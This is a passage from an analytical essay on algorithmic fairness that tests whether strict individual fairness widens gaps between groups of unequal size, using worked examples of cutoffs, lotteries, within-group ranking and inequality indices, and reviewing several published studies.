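| DUCB | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| SWUCB | 1.27 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| MetaCUB | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.97 |

UCB treats each pairing of a person and a resource as a separate option and picks the one with the highest total of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty. Two variants handle old results differently: DUCB gives them less weight, and SWUCB ignores them. EXP3 picks at random, with higher odds for options that have done well. Under UCB, White students received aid at 4.3 times the rate of Black students. MetaCUB kept every group within 4 percent of the average.

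When results arrived immediately, UCB's figures were 1.29 for White students and 0.48 for Black students. MetaCUB's were 1.03 for White students and 1.02 for Black students, but 0.84 for Asian students. On the job-training data, the paper reports figures only for Black and Hispanic participants, and methods without group budgets did not always disadvantage the same group. With delayed results, DUCB gave Black participants 1.29 times the mean rate and Hispanic participants 0.79 times, while MetaCUB gave both groups 0.98 times. MetaCUB came closest to the best achievable total outcome in every setting.

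The sizes of these gaps are less reliable than their direction. If each figure is a group's rate divided by the overall rate, the average of the figures, weighted by group size, has to be 1. But when results arrived without delay, EXP3's figures for the students ranged from 0.32 to 0.91, which would put every group below the overall rate. The figures for delayed results are also hard to reconcile with one another. UCB's can average 1 only if White students are between 54 and 62 percent of the total, and DUCB's only if they are between 90 and 94 percent, although both methods ran on the same students.

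Even if every figure were right, the experiments would not test the claim, because none of the competing methods enforces individual fairness, although they make decisions about individuals. UCB can select one of two nearly identical students and pass over the other. Its uncertainty bonus can also put a student ahead of one with a higher expected outcome, which violates merit-based individual fairness.

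The experiments do not vary group sizes either, and the paper does not report them. To test the claim, a researcher would need to impose a similarity condition, tighten it in steps, and repeat this with groups of different relative sizes.

### What the two cited papers contain

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), one of the papers cited for the claim, the philosopher Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly is not enough to make a decision fair. In one example, an admissions system recommends rejecting every applicant. It treats everyone alike, but applicants who would have done well at college can rightly complain. In another, the designers of a system that scores people's risk of reoffending raise every score by the same amount for no reason.

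The gap between groups doesn't widen in either example. When a college rejects everyone, both groups have a selection rate of zero, and when every risk score rises by 5 points, the difference between the groups' average scores stays the same. This is true for groups of any size. Fleisher's other objections concern how anyone could build a sound similarity metric, and they don't rely on group size either.

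Fleisher does support the weaker claim that individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness. A similarity metric may contain biases that nobody notices until they add up across a group, and group criteria can catch these biases. Fleisher therefore recommends using both kinds of standard. He also warns that merit-based fairness is likely to reproduce existing bias, because oppression affects who gets the chance to acquire merit. This argument concerns existing inequality between the groups, and it would apply equally to groups of the same size.

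The other cited paper, a survey of fairness measures by Castelnovo and colleagues, discusses group size in one passage, on bias in training data. They note that a protected group may be a small minority even in a representative sample. A model may then learn less accurately for that group, or ignore its errors on the group because there are so few of them. This could happen whether or not anyone requires individual fairness.

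Their experiments compare several ways of building a model, including a shared rule that leaves out only the sensitive attribute, a rule that also drops features correlated with it, and a rule that imposes equal selection rates. They used the Adult income data, where the sensitive attribute is sex, and two synthetic data sets of 15,000 people each. A simulated coin toss assigned each synthetic person to a group, so the two groups were about the same size. The table gives the impact ratios.

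| Data | Shared rule | Correlated features also dropped | Equal rates imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Synthetic, outcome strongly tied to group | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic, outcome less tied to group | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The shared rule left the largest disparities in the synthetic data, where the two groups were the same size. The disparity was worst where the outcome depended most on group membership. Group size may also have an effect, but these results show that a rule that ignores group membership can leave a very large gap even between groups of equal size.

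On the synthetic data, dropping the correlated features nearly equalized the selection rates while still giving people with the same features the same decision. On the Adult dataset, it raised the impact ratio only to 0.74. Dropping the features also reduced accuracy. On the synthetic data where the outcome was strongly tied to group, a standard accuracy score fell from 98.4 to 50.4, where 50 is no better than guessing. Castelnovo and colleagues conclude that individual and group fairness are not in conflict "in general", and that the real disagreement is over which differences between people a decision may take into account.

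Neither paper therefore documents the effect that Almasi and Anahideh describe. Benítez-Peña and colleagues claim more cautiously in their survey that strict individual fairness "can preserve group-level disparities". A gap can only widen relative to some baseline, and Almasi and Anahideh do not give one. Any rule that leaves selection rates unequal has a wider gap than a rule that equalizes them, whatever the group sizes, but tightening the similarity condition lowers the maximum gap.

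### What "scale effects" could mean

The phrase could refer to at least four things:

- Totals: when everyone has the same chance, a larger group receives more places.
- A common cutoff: when one cutoff applies to everyone, the larger group's scores largely determine where it falls.
- Averaged measures: Speicher and colleagues show that their inequality index splits into a part within groups and a part between them, so the total can fall while the part between groups rises.
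- A rule fitted to the majority: *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, unequal group sizes alone create a gap, even if the make-up of each group stays the same.

If every student has the same chance p of a place, the expected difference between the groups' totals is p × (size of A − size of B). In the district, A has nine times as many students as B, so a 10 percent chance for everyone gives A 90 places and B 10 on average. If A grew to 9,900 students and the district added enough places to keep everyone's chance at 10 percent, A would get 990 places and B would still get 10. The difference in places would rise from 80 to 980, though no student's chance had changed and the group gap was still zero.

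The claim can be true of total places, depending on the starting allocation. Suppose the district starts with the allocation that satisfies equal opportunity, with 75 places for A and 25 for B, and then adopts the strictest possible similarity condition, under which everyone has the same chance. The expected split becomes 90 and 10, so the difference in places widens from 50 to 80, while the gap in selection rates closes from 16.7 percentage points to zero. But if the district starts with the flawed model that gave 95 places to A and 5 to B, the same change narrows the difference in places from 90 to 80.

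Equalizing the totals would mean giving 50 places to each group, so half of B's students would get tutoring, compared with 5.6 percent of A's. Almasi and Anahideh's experiments compare allocation rates instead of totals, and on that measure the 90/10 split scores a perfect 1 for both groups. If "disparities" means the same thing in their claim as in their experiments, the larger group's larger total cannot widen them.

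## Does one cutoff for everyone widen the gap as the numbers grow?

A common cutoff looks like the most promising interpretation of "scale effects." It is also the simplest way to meet merit-based individual fairness, because the allocator ranks all the applicants and serves those at the top.

Suppose the school district also runs an advanced mathematics class with 100 places and fills it by marks on an entrance test. Marks in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Group A averages 50 and group B averages 45, a difference of half a standard deviation, which is moderate by the guidelines cited in *Variability Matters*. For now, assume that marks measure merit correctly.

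The cutoff c has to fill the places exactly:

(A's share of applicants) × P(mark > c | A) + (B's share of applicants) × P(mark > c | B) = places ÷ applicants

No simple formula gives c, but a computer can find it by trying values. With 900 applicants from A, 100 from B and 100 places, the cutoff is 62.4. That is 1.24 standard deviations above A's average and 1.74 above B's, so 10.7 percent of A and 4.1 percent of B get in. Weighted by group size, those rates average 10 percent, which matches 100 places for 1,000 applicants.

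### Changing the mix of applicants

The table keeps 1,000 applicants and 100 places and changes only A's share of the applicants.

| A's share | Cutoff | Selection rates, A / B | Group gap | Impact ratio | Places, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.5 | 19.9% / 8.9% | 11.0 points | 0.45 | 20 / 80 |
| 50% | 60.7 | 14.2% / 5.8% | 8.4 points | 0.41 | 71 / 29 |
| 90% | 62.4 | 10.7% / 4.1% | 6.6 points | 0.38 | 96 / 4 |
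| 99% | 62.8 | 10.1% / 3.8% | 6.3 points | 0.37 | 99.6 / 0.4 |

As the higher-scoring group, A, makes up more of the applicants, the cutoff rises and both groups' selection rates fall. A's rate falls by more percentage points, so the gap narrows. The gap is widest when A is small, because its members then compete mostly against people with lower marks. The impact ratio gets slightly worse as A grows, from 0.46 when A is a negligible part of the pool to 0.37 when A is nearly all of it.

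A B student's chance of a place falls from 5.8 to 3.8 percent as A grows from half of the applicants to 99 percent. Almasi and Anahideh's experiments use each group's rate divided by the overall rate. On that measure, B falls from 0.58 to 0.38, but A falls further, from 1.42 to 1.01, so the gap between the groups narrows.

Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, tabulate the same relationship for employers who hire from the top of a ranked list. When 10 percent of the majority get in and the averages are half a standard deviation apart, 3.8 percent of the minority do, which matches the last row above. Their table has no column for group size. Once an employer knows the majority's rate, the minority's follows from the distance between the averages, so the mix of applicants matters only because it moves the cutoff. With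 a difference of this size, the impact ratio stays below 0.8, the threshold in the US four-fifths rule, until the majority's rate is well above 75 percent. (The chapter's text states that the ratio rises as the averages move apart, but its table has it falling.)

These are expected rates, and a small group's actual rate can differ greatly from them. Sackett and colleagues work out the case of 30 jobs and 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority. Even if both groups have the same average score, the ratio of their selection rates falls below 0.8 in 24 percent of draws. If the averages are half a standard deviation apart, the ratio still reaches 0.8 in about 12 percent. In the district's 99 percent case, the ten B students would get no places in about two years out of three, compared with one year out of three if each had the same 10 percent chance as everyone else.

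### Keeping 100 places while the pool grows

If places grew in proportion to applicants, none of the rates would change, because the equation contains only the fraction served and the groups' shares. The rates do change if the district keeps 100 places while the pool grows. In this table the two groups are always the same size.

| Applicants | Cutoff | Selection rates, A / B | Group gap | Impact ratio | Places, A / B |
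|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.7 | 14.2% / 5.8% | 8.4 points | 0.41 | 71 / 29 |
| 10,000 | 71.5 | 1.59% / 0.41% | 1.19 points | 0.26 | 80 / 20 |
| 100,000 | 79.3 | 0.170% / 0.030% | 0.14 points | 0.18 | 85 / 15 |

An A student is 2.4 times as likely as a B student to get a place in the smallest pool and 5.6 times as likely in the largest, and B's places fall from 29 to 15. Yet the gap in percentage points shrinks almost to zero, because it cannot exceed A's own rate, which is 0.17 percent in the largest pool. The impact ratio is therefore more informative when a good is very scarce.

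A larger number of applicants can make a common cutoff harsher on the lower-scoring group, but only by increasing scarcity. The groups' relative sizes matter very little. If A made up 90 percent of the 100,000 applicants instead of half, the impact ratio would be 0.17 instead of 0.18.

### Why small differences grow at the top

Both groups thin out as marks rise, but B thins out faster, because any high mark is further from B's average than from A's. For groups of equal size, the number of A students per B student at a given mark is

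e^(0.5z + 0.125)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the mark exceeds A's average. There are 1.1 A students per B student at a mark of 50, 1.9 at 60, 3.1 at 70 and 5.1 at 80. Every extra 10 marks multiplies the figure by about 1.65, so the ratio keeps getting worse as the cutoff climbs.

The gap in points is widest, at 19.7 points, when the cutoff is 47.5, halfway between the two averages. No rule based only on these marks can leave a wider gap, however many people apply, because the two curves cross at 47.5, with every mark above it more common in A and every mark below it more common in B.

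Differences in spread can matter more than differences in averages. Suppose both groups average 50, but A's marks have a standard deviation of 12 and B's of 10. If the groups are the same size and a tenth of all applicants get in, the admission rates are 12.0 percent for A and 8.0 percent for B, an impact ratio of 0.66. With 100 places for 100,000 applicants, the ratio is 0.13, lower than when the averages differed by 5 marks. When most applicants get in, B has the higher rate, because A also has more of the very low marks. If 90 percent get in, the rates are 88 percent for A and 92 percent for B.

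*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves the general version of this when the extra spread is only noise. In its model, both groups have the same distribution of true quality, but the decision maker estimates quality less accurately for one group. If fewer than half of the applicants get in, a single cutoff admits a smaller share of the group with the more accurate estimates.

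When the extra spread in A's marks is luck, a single cutoff is also a poor way to find the best people. Suppose true ability averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8 in both groups, and luck on the test raises the standard deviation of the marks to 12 in A and 10 in B. A mark of 70 then suggests a true ability of about 59 for an A student and 63 for a B student, because more of A's spread is luck. If the district took the top tenth of each group instead of using one cutoff, the average ability of the class would rise from 60.1 to 60.3. Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal selection rates always improve quality in their model when selection has one stage. The result depends on the extra spread being luck. If A really had more students of exceptional ability, equal rates would lower the quality of the class.

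A group's size does not by itself determine how noisy its estimates are. Emelianov and colleagues expect a minority to have noisier estimates when past data on it are scarce, and a strict common cutoff would then favour the smaller group. But better information can also make a group's predictions more spread out. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) simulate a capacity of 1 percent, and most of the places go to the group whose predictions are more spread out because the model has more information about it.

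The gap between groups at one cutoff is a poor guide to the gap at another. The groups with spreads of 12 and 10 have the same average and the same selection rate at a cutoff of 50, but the ratio of their selection rates is 0.13 when the cutoff is near the top. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, applied a range of standard bias corrections to the Adult income data and found that the gap varied widely with the share of people selected. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Centric Fairness*, recommend measuring the gap only over the range of scores where the cutoff could plausibly fall. A lender that never lends to the bottom half of applicants has no reason to correct differences there, and doing so can make the predictions worse.

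### Replacing the cutoff with a gradual lottery

The single cutoff satisfies merit-based fairness but violates similarity-based fairness, because students just above and just below it get opposite results. No finite slope L allows such a jump, so the earth mover's bound does not limit the gap.

A gradual lottery satisfies both standards. Students below a starting mark have no chance of a place, and above it the chance rises by a fixed amount per mark until it reaches 100 percent. Nobody has a better chance than someone with a higher mark, so the rule is still fair in the merit-based sense. The table again uses 900 applicants from A and 100 from B, with each starting mark set so that the lottery fills 100 places on average.

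| Rule | Selection rates, A / B | Group gap | Ceiling on the gap | Impact ratio | Average mark of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 10.7% / 4.1% | 6.6 points | none | 0.38 | 67.2 |
| Chance rises 4 points per mark | 10.6% / 4.8% | 5.8 points | 20 points | 0.45 | 64.2 |
| Chance rises 2 points per mark | 10.5% / 5.6% | 4.9 points | 10 points | 0.53 | 61.1 |
| Chance rises 1 point per mark | 10.4% / 6.6% | 3.8 points | 5 points | 0.64 | 57.8 |
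| Same chance for everyone | 10% / 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 49.5 |

Moving down the table, the similar-treatment rule gets stricter and the gap narrows on both measures, which is the opposite of what Almasi and Anahideh claim. The last column shows the drawback. When the chance of a place rises by 2 percentage points per mark, the lottery starts at a mark of 47.7, and a student with 80 has only a 65 percent chance.

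Making A larger doesn't reverse this. With 2 points per mark, the gap is 5.7 points when the groups are equal in size, 4.9 when A is 90 percent of applicants and 4.8 when A is 99 percent. But the lottery is hardly better than the cutoff when places are scarce. With 100 places for 100,000 applicants and equal groups, its impact ratio is 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the cutoff, because everyone's chance is so small that a limit on percentage-point differences has little effect.

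### Ranking people within their own group

The calculations so far assume that a mark of 60 means the same thing in both groups. In *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017) consider cases where it doesn't. A university that is hiring, for example, might have to compare candidates from fields with very different citation habits. Some defenders of affirmative action make a similar point about the SAT, the US college admissions test, since richer families can pay for preparation courses and repeated attempts. Kearns, Roth and Wu therefore define quality as a person's rank within their own population, so a mathematician in the top 2 percent of mathematicians counts as better than a historian in the top 5 percent of historians.

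In the district, this means admitting the top tenth of each group. The cutoffs are 62.8 for A and 57.8 for B, and B gets ten places instead of four. Ranks within a group are evenly spread whatever the distribution of marks, so selecting by rank gives equal selection rates. Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove this for a decision maker who repeatedly picks the candidate who ranks highest relative to their own group. They also tested the approach on US census data, with estimated income as the score and ten candidates at a time drawn from the six largest ethnic groups. Their method selected nearly the same percentage of each group, while methods that favored the highest raw scores selected smaller percentages from four of the six.

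The loss in marks is small when the lower-scoring group is small. The average mark of the class falls by less than 0.2, from 67.2 to 67.0, because only six places go to different people. With groups of equal size, it falls by about 0.5. The general reason, according to Goethals and colleagues, is that the fraction of decisions an equalizing rule has to swap can't be larger than the smallest group's share of the population.

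The objection comes from the six A students who lose their places. They scored between 62.4 and 62.8, and some of the B students who replace them scored 58. Merit-based fairness, measured by raw marks, forbids this. In the experiments in *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021), merit-based fairness got worse when the selection also had to satisfy constraints such as equal selection rates. Grazzi and colleagues show that the two aims can conflict permanently when groups have different score distributions. A rule that always picks the best rank can fall further behind on raw scores round after round, and a rule that always picks the best raw score can do the same on rank.

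Whether the objection succeeds depends on why B's average is lower. If A's students got their extra 5 marks from coaching, a B student with 58 is as able as an A student with 63, and ranking within groups corrects an error. If the marks reflect how much mathematics the students know, the B student is less prepared for the class. To find out which is true, the district could check whether B students admitted with 58 do as well in the class as A students admitted with 63. Coaching may explain only part of the difference, but ranking within groups always removes all of it. If coaching accounted for 2 of the 5 marks, the district could add 2 marks to every B student's score, and B would get six places. The question matters less for hiring in the United States, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed converting scores to percentiles within groups, according to Portland State University's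 *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*.

There is also a practical difficulty, and here group size does matter. A student's rank among this year's applicants is only an estimate of their rank in the population they come from. The best of ten B applicants might be anywhere from the top 0.5 percent to the top 26 percent of all such students, while the best of 100 is very probably in the top 3 percent. Kearns, Roth and Wu consider three versions of fairness under this uncertainty:

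- Ex-post fairness: everyone who gets a place truly ranks at least as high as everyone who doesn't. This is impossible to guarantee from a sample.
- Ex-interim fairness: for the applicants who actually turned up, a lower-ranked person never has a better chance than a higher-ranked one.
- Ex-ante fairness: the same is true on average over all the pools of applicants that might have turned up. If the groups are the same size, picking the best observed ranks is enough.

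In its exact form, the ex-interim version can force the district to choose almost at random. Suppose Ana is the best applicant in A, Ben is second in B and Alma is third in A. Ana clearly outranks Alma, because they belong to the same group. But nobody can be confident that Ana ranks higher in A than Ben does in B, or that Ben ranks higher in B than Alma does in A. Ana and Ben must therefore have equal chances, as must Ben and Alma, so Ana and Alma have equal chances too. The same reasoning continues down the list until nearly everyone has the same chance.

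Kearns, Roth and Wu allow a lower-ranked person's chance of selection to exceed a higher-ranked person's, but only by a limited factor. Their algorithm adjusts each applicant's observed rank for uncertainty, adds random noise, and picks the best results, so people of similar rank have similar chances. In a simulation with groups of 100 and 50 and 15 places, no one's chance was more than 1.56 times that of a better-ranked person, although the algorithm guaranteed only a factor of about 22,000 at that setting. The people selected ranked about 20 percentiles lower, on average, than the best possible choice. Picking the best observed ranks would usually lose less quality, but it failed to select the truly best 15 in about 87 percent of trials, and each failure gave someone a place ahead of a better-ranked person who had no chance.

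The loss shrinks as the groups grow, at a rate that depends on the size of the smallest group. Grazzi and colleagues find the same dependence in their method, whose guarantee weakens as the rarest group becomes rarer. If one group had ten members and the other had a million, the group of ten would be harder to rank reliably.

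## Can less inequality between individuals mean more between groups?

It can, if individual fairness means a low inequality index. Lowering the index can open a gap between groups where there was none, and a given index value allows a wider gap when one group is much larger than the other. This reading of "scale effects" comes closest to making Almasi and Anahideh's claim true.

### How the index splits

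The index that Speicher and colleagues use belongs to a family that economists call generalized entropy. For n people whose benefits b average μ, the general formula is:

E = 1 / (nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(b / μ)^α − 1]

Raising the parameter α makes the index more sensitive to differences among the people with the highest benefits. Speicher and colleagues set α to 2 in their experiments, so the index equals half the squared ratio of the standard deviation of benefits to their mean.

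The benefit can be any quantity that is never negative. Speicher and colleagues score each decision 0, 1 or 2 according to what the person deserved, but to compare selection rates they give a benefit of 1 to everyone selected and 0 to everyone else. A planner could also use each person's chance of getting a place as the benefit.

The index stays the same if two people swap benefits, if everyone's benefit is multiplied by the same number, or if the whole population is copied several times over. It always falls when some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as the transfer doesn't reverse which of them is better off.

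The index also splits exactly into two parts, which the Gini coefficient, a more familiar measure of inequality, does not. If group g has n_g members and an average benefit of μ_g, then at α = 2

within-group part = Σ (n_g / n) × (μ_g / μ)² × (index inside group g)

between-group part = Σ (n_g / 2n) × [(μ_g / μ)² − 1]

The between-group part is what the index would be if everyone received their own group's average.

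Suppose group A has 900 people, group B has 100, and the average benefit is 1. One allocation spreads benefits unevenly within A. Another gives everyone in the same group the same benefit, but gives members of A more than members of B.

| Allocation | Benefits in A | Benefits in B | Within-group part | Between-group part | Index | Difference in group means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven inside A | half 0.5, half 1.5 | 1 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.1125 | 0 |
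| Favours A | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.01125 | 0.01125 | 0.5 |

Switching to the allocation that favours A cuts the index by 90 percent, but it lowers B's average benefit from the same as A's to about half of A's. The index does not depend on scale, so the same numbers describe the school district's 100 tutoring places if a benefit of 1 stands for a 10 percent chance of a place. Under the uneven allocation, half of A's students have a 5 percent chance, the other half have 15 percent, and everyone in B has 10 percent. Under the allocation that favours A, A's students have 10.5 percent and B's have 5.5. The gap between the groups' averages widens from zero to 5 percentage points.

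A strict limit on the index allows this switch but doesn't force it. If the district had to bring the index below 0.02, it could also narrow the chances inside A to 8 and 12 percent and leave B at 10 percent. The index would then be 0.018, with no gap between the groups' average chances. The district's choice would depend on its other goals.

### Why a gap costs less when one group is small

For two groups, the between-group part has a simple form. Let s be the larger group's share of the population, m the average benefit, and D the difference between the two groups' averages.

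1. If the larger group is ahead, its average is m + (1 − s)D and the smaller group's is m − sD. The larger group stays closer to the overall average because it makes up most of it.
2. The squared distances from m are (1 − s)²D² and s²D².
3. Weighting each by its group's share gives s(1 − s)²D² + (1 − s)s²D², which simplifies to s(1 − s)D².
4. The index divides by 2m², so the between-group part is

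s(1 − s)D² / (2m²)

The result is the same if the smaller group is ahead. In the example, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5² / 2 gives 0.01125, as in the table.

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the groups are equal in size, 0.09 at 90 to 10 and 0.0099 at 99 to 1. A given difference therefore adds less to the index as the group sizes become more unequal. The next table shows what a limit of 0.01 allows if the average benefit is 1 and everyone in a group gets the same benefit.

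| A's share | Largest difference allowed | Averages at that point, A / B | Index if B gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 | 1.14 / 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 1.07 / 0.72 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1.05 / 0.58 | 0.056 |
| 99% | no effective limit if A is ahead | 1.01 / 0 | 0.005 |

At 99 to 1, the planner can give B nothing while using only half of the allowance. A limit of 0.01 lets the planner completely exclude any group that makes up less than about 2 percent of the population.

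Real models score far above 0.01, so a realistic limit would have to be higher. Speicher and colleagues report an index of 0.145 for a logistic regression model with 66 percent accuracy on the COMPAS reoffending data set. If a group made up 22 percent of the population and all its members deserved a favourable decision, a rule that refused every one of them and made no other mistakes would score 0.14.

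Only the groups' relative sizes matter. If A and B both grew tenfold, the index and its two parts would stay the same.

The formula also explains why, in Speicher and colleagues' example with groups of 70 and 30 percent, the index is higher when the larger group has the higher error rate. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.21 in both cases, but the average benefit m differs. The benefit here is 1 for each person the rule correctly turns down, so m is 0.26 when the larger group has the higher error rate and 0.34 when the smaller group does. Dividing by a smaller m gives a larger index.

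Speicher and colleagues regard the weighting by group size as a strength. They point out that accuracy depends on how many people a model misjudges, and that it is unclear why measures of unfairness should ignore those numbers. This is reasonable if the goal is to count how many people a rule harms, but it conflicts with the usual purpose of group fairness, which is to protect people who are few in number.

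A stricter limit on the index lowers the largest possible difference between groups, which is m × √(2 × limit / (s(1 − s))). Cutting the limit to a quarter halves this maximum, and a limit of zero gives everyone the same benefit. The actual gap can still grow as the maximum falls, as it can under the earth mover's bound on similarity-based rules. Group size affects this maximum but not the earth mover's bound.

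### What the index would favour in the tutoring district

The result is starker with the benefit score for deserved decisions, because the index can stay the same while B's pass rate changes. In the district, 150 students in A and 50 in B need tutoring, and there are 100 places. The average benefit is 0.9 whoever gets the places, because 200 students deserve a place and 100 receive one. If all the places go to needy students, the 100 needy students who miss out score 0 and everyone else scores 1. The index is then 0.056 for any split of the places between A and B, although B's pass rate is 60 percent with a 90/10 split, 75 percent with a 75/25 split and 90 percent with a 60/40 split.

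The index changes only when a place goes to a student who doesn't need it, and each such place adds 0.0012. Suppose the district has good records on A but cannot tell which students in B need help. It reserves 40 places for B and fills them at random. Half of B needs tutoring, so about 20 of those places go to students who need it. The other 60 places all go to students in A who need tutoring.

| | 60 places to A, 40 drawn at random in B | All 100 places to A |
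|---|---|---|
| Index | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Average benefit, A / B | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.50 |
| Pass rate, A / B | 90% / 70% | 94% / 50% |
| Students who pass | 880 | 900 |

Excluding group B entirely gives the lower index. It also helps 20 more students pass, so the lower index is reasonable here. The index measures how many people get less or more than they deserve, and a district that targets its places badly makes more of these mistakes. But a planner who told the algorithm to minimise "individual unfairness" in this sense would be telling it to exclude group B.

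The equal average benefits in the 60/40 column also hide errors that partly cancel. In B, 30 needy students miss out and 20 students receive places they don't need. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* that the between-group part is zero if two groups have the same share of members wrongly selected and the same share wrongly refused, but that a between-group part of zero doesn't guarantee that the shares match.

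### Averages over pairs

The Gini coefficient, like the index, gives a small group little weight. It averages the differences between all pairs of people. When everyone within each group gets the same amount, it equals s(1 − s)D / m, which has the same size factor, s(1 − s), as the index. The coefficient falls from 0.25 under the allocation that is uneven inside A to 0.045 under the one that favours A. If a planner gives one group nothing and everyone else an equal amount, the Gini coefficient equals the excluded group's share of the population, so excluding 5 percent of people gives a coefficient of 0.05.

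Similarity-based fairness can suffer the same weakness if it applies to most pairs of people instead of all of them. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, study a version that exempts a small share of pairs. Pick two people at random, and let p be the chance each has of selection and d the distance between them. The rule is approximately fair if

P(|p(x) − p(y)| > d(x, y) + slack) ≤ exempt share

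Rothblum and Yona have good reasons for relaxing the condition. A model that satisfies it for every pair of people in its training data may violate it for people it has not seen. They also construct a learning problem in which a simple rule is perfectly fair and accurate, yet, under mild cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner that must satisfy the condition for every pair does much better than guessing. If a small share of pairs is exempt, efficient learning becomes possible, and fairness on a large enough sample carries over to the population.

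Exempting a share of pairs can leave small groups unprotected, as Rothblum and Yona acknowledge. If A has 90 percent of the people and B has the rest, 81 percent of random pairs are within A, 18 percent are mixed, and 1 percent are within B. If no one in B resembles anyone in A, exempting 1 percent of pairs lets the planner treat B's members in any way, such as giving one of two identical students in B a place and the other no chance.

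If B's members do resemble people in A, the mixed pairs offer some protection, but how much depends on the groups' sizes. Exempting 2 percent of all pairs covers at most 4 percent of the mixed pairs when the groups are equal in size, and at most 11 percent when the split is 90 to 10. At 99 to 1, it can cover every pair that includes anyone from B, so the condition no longer constrains how the planner treats B. Rothblum and Yona's guarantee protects any group whose share of the population is well above the exempt share, including groups that nobody listed in advance.

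A planner who minimises the average violation over all pairs has the same problem, even if no one is exempt. Suppose the average violation is 0.10 for every type of pair, and a new model reduces it to 0.09 inside A. If A has 90% of the people and B has 10%, the average violation inside B could rise from 0.10 to 0.91 without changing the overall average.

The original condition has no such loophole because it covers every pair. A single pair of similar students with very different chances violates it, regardless of the size of their groups. Whether "strict individual fairness" protects a small group therefore depends a good deal on whether "strict" means a low average or a rule without exceptions.

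### What happened when researchers tightened the index

A theorem by Speicher and colleagues shows when the effect in these examples must occur. Among all rules that reach a required accuracy, if the rule with the lowest index does not also have the smallest between-group part, then any rule that does have the smallest between-group part has a higher index. They meant this as a warning to people who correct only group differences. It also means that a designer who switches from minimising the difference between groups to minimising the whole index will widen that difference whenever the two aims lead to different rules.

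Their experiment also tested the effect they had warned about. They gradually tightened a limit on the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants in the COMPAS data. As they did, unfairness within the white group rose almost steadily, and the overall index also rose over part of the range.

Jin and colleagues did the experiment that bears on the claim about individual fairness. They trained models to make as few errors as possible while keeping the index below a cap, and then tightened the cap. They used four data sets:

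- Adult, divided into men and women
- COMPAS, divided into white and African American defendants
- a law school data set, where the model predicts who passes the bar exam, by sex
- a Dutch census, where it predicts who has a prestigious occupation, by sex

They trained on 70 percent of each data set and tested on the rest. For the group comparisons they set α to 1 and scored a wrongful refusal as 3, a correct decision as 8 and an undeserved selection as 13.

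Tightening the cap lowered the index and raised the error rate, as expected, but its effect on groups differed between datasets. On Adult, the between-group part rose as the cap tightened, and the difference between men's and women's false negative rates grew. On COMPAS, both fell. The between-group part was always very small compared with the index. Jin and colleagues conclude that the experiments do not clearly show how the cap affects the between-group part, and they leave open when the two move together. Their plots show the direction of each change, but they give no table of sizes.

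The mixed result is less surprising given how Jin and colleagues applied the cap. They trained a single logistic regression model and then chose among 201 possible cutoffs on its score, or a random mixture of them. The cap could therefore only move a cutoff shared by all groups, which can widen the gap between groups on one data set and narrow it on another. Speicher and colleagues found on both Adult and COMPAS that the index of ordinary models kept rising as the models rejected more people. If the same held here, tightening the cap mostly meant selecting more people, which a district with 100 places could not do.

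The choice of scores is also arbitrary. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the district's index is 0.056 when every place goes to a needy student. With scores of 3, 8 and 13, the same decisions give 0.020 (at α = 2), because the larger constant makes everyone's benefits look more alike. A cap of 0.03 would forbid the allocation on the first scale and allow it on the second. Jin and colleagues warn that too large a constant can make unfairness hard to detect.

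Groups can fare quite differently even when the between-group part is very small. As Speicher and colleagues varied the cutoff on COMPAS, the index for logistic regression reached nearly 0.6, but the between-group part never exceeded 0.01. They suggest that this is because there are far more individuals than groups, and they show that the between-group part grows as the groups become finer. If every person were a separate group, it would equal the whole index. The between-group part is also small because the index squares differences, and group averages usually differ by a few tenths, while two people's scores can differ by 1 or 2. With two groups of equal size and an average benefit of 1, a difference of 0.2 between the group averages adds only 0.005 to the index, although most people would consider a gap of that size serious.

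### Recommender systems and social media

In *Stairway to Fairness* (2025), Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues compared the two kinds of inequality in recommender systems, which suggest films, jobs or music. They tested four language models as recommenders, each with and without details such as the user's age and gender in the prompt. They scored each user's recommendations from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the items the user went on to choose appeared nearer the top of the list. Then they measured inequality in those scores between individuals and between groups.

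On a data set of film ratings, GLM-4-9B's Gini coefficient for quality was 0.130 between 12 groups defined by gender, age and occupation, and 0.705 between individuals. The groups had similar averages, but quality varied widely from user to user. Inequality between groups generally grew as the researchers divided users more finely, while inequality within groups stayed about as high as inequality between individuals.

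Comparing two of these systems gives a real case of less inequality between individuals and more between groups. Both used prompts without personal details.

| Model | Average score | Spread between individuals | Spread between groups | Gini, individuals | Gini, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.231 | 0.330 | 0.055 | 0.705 | 0.130 |
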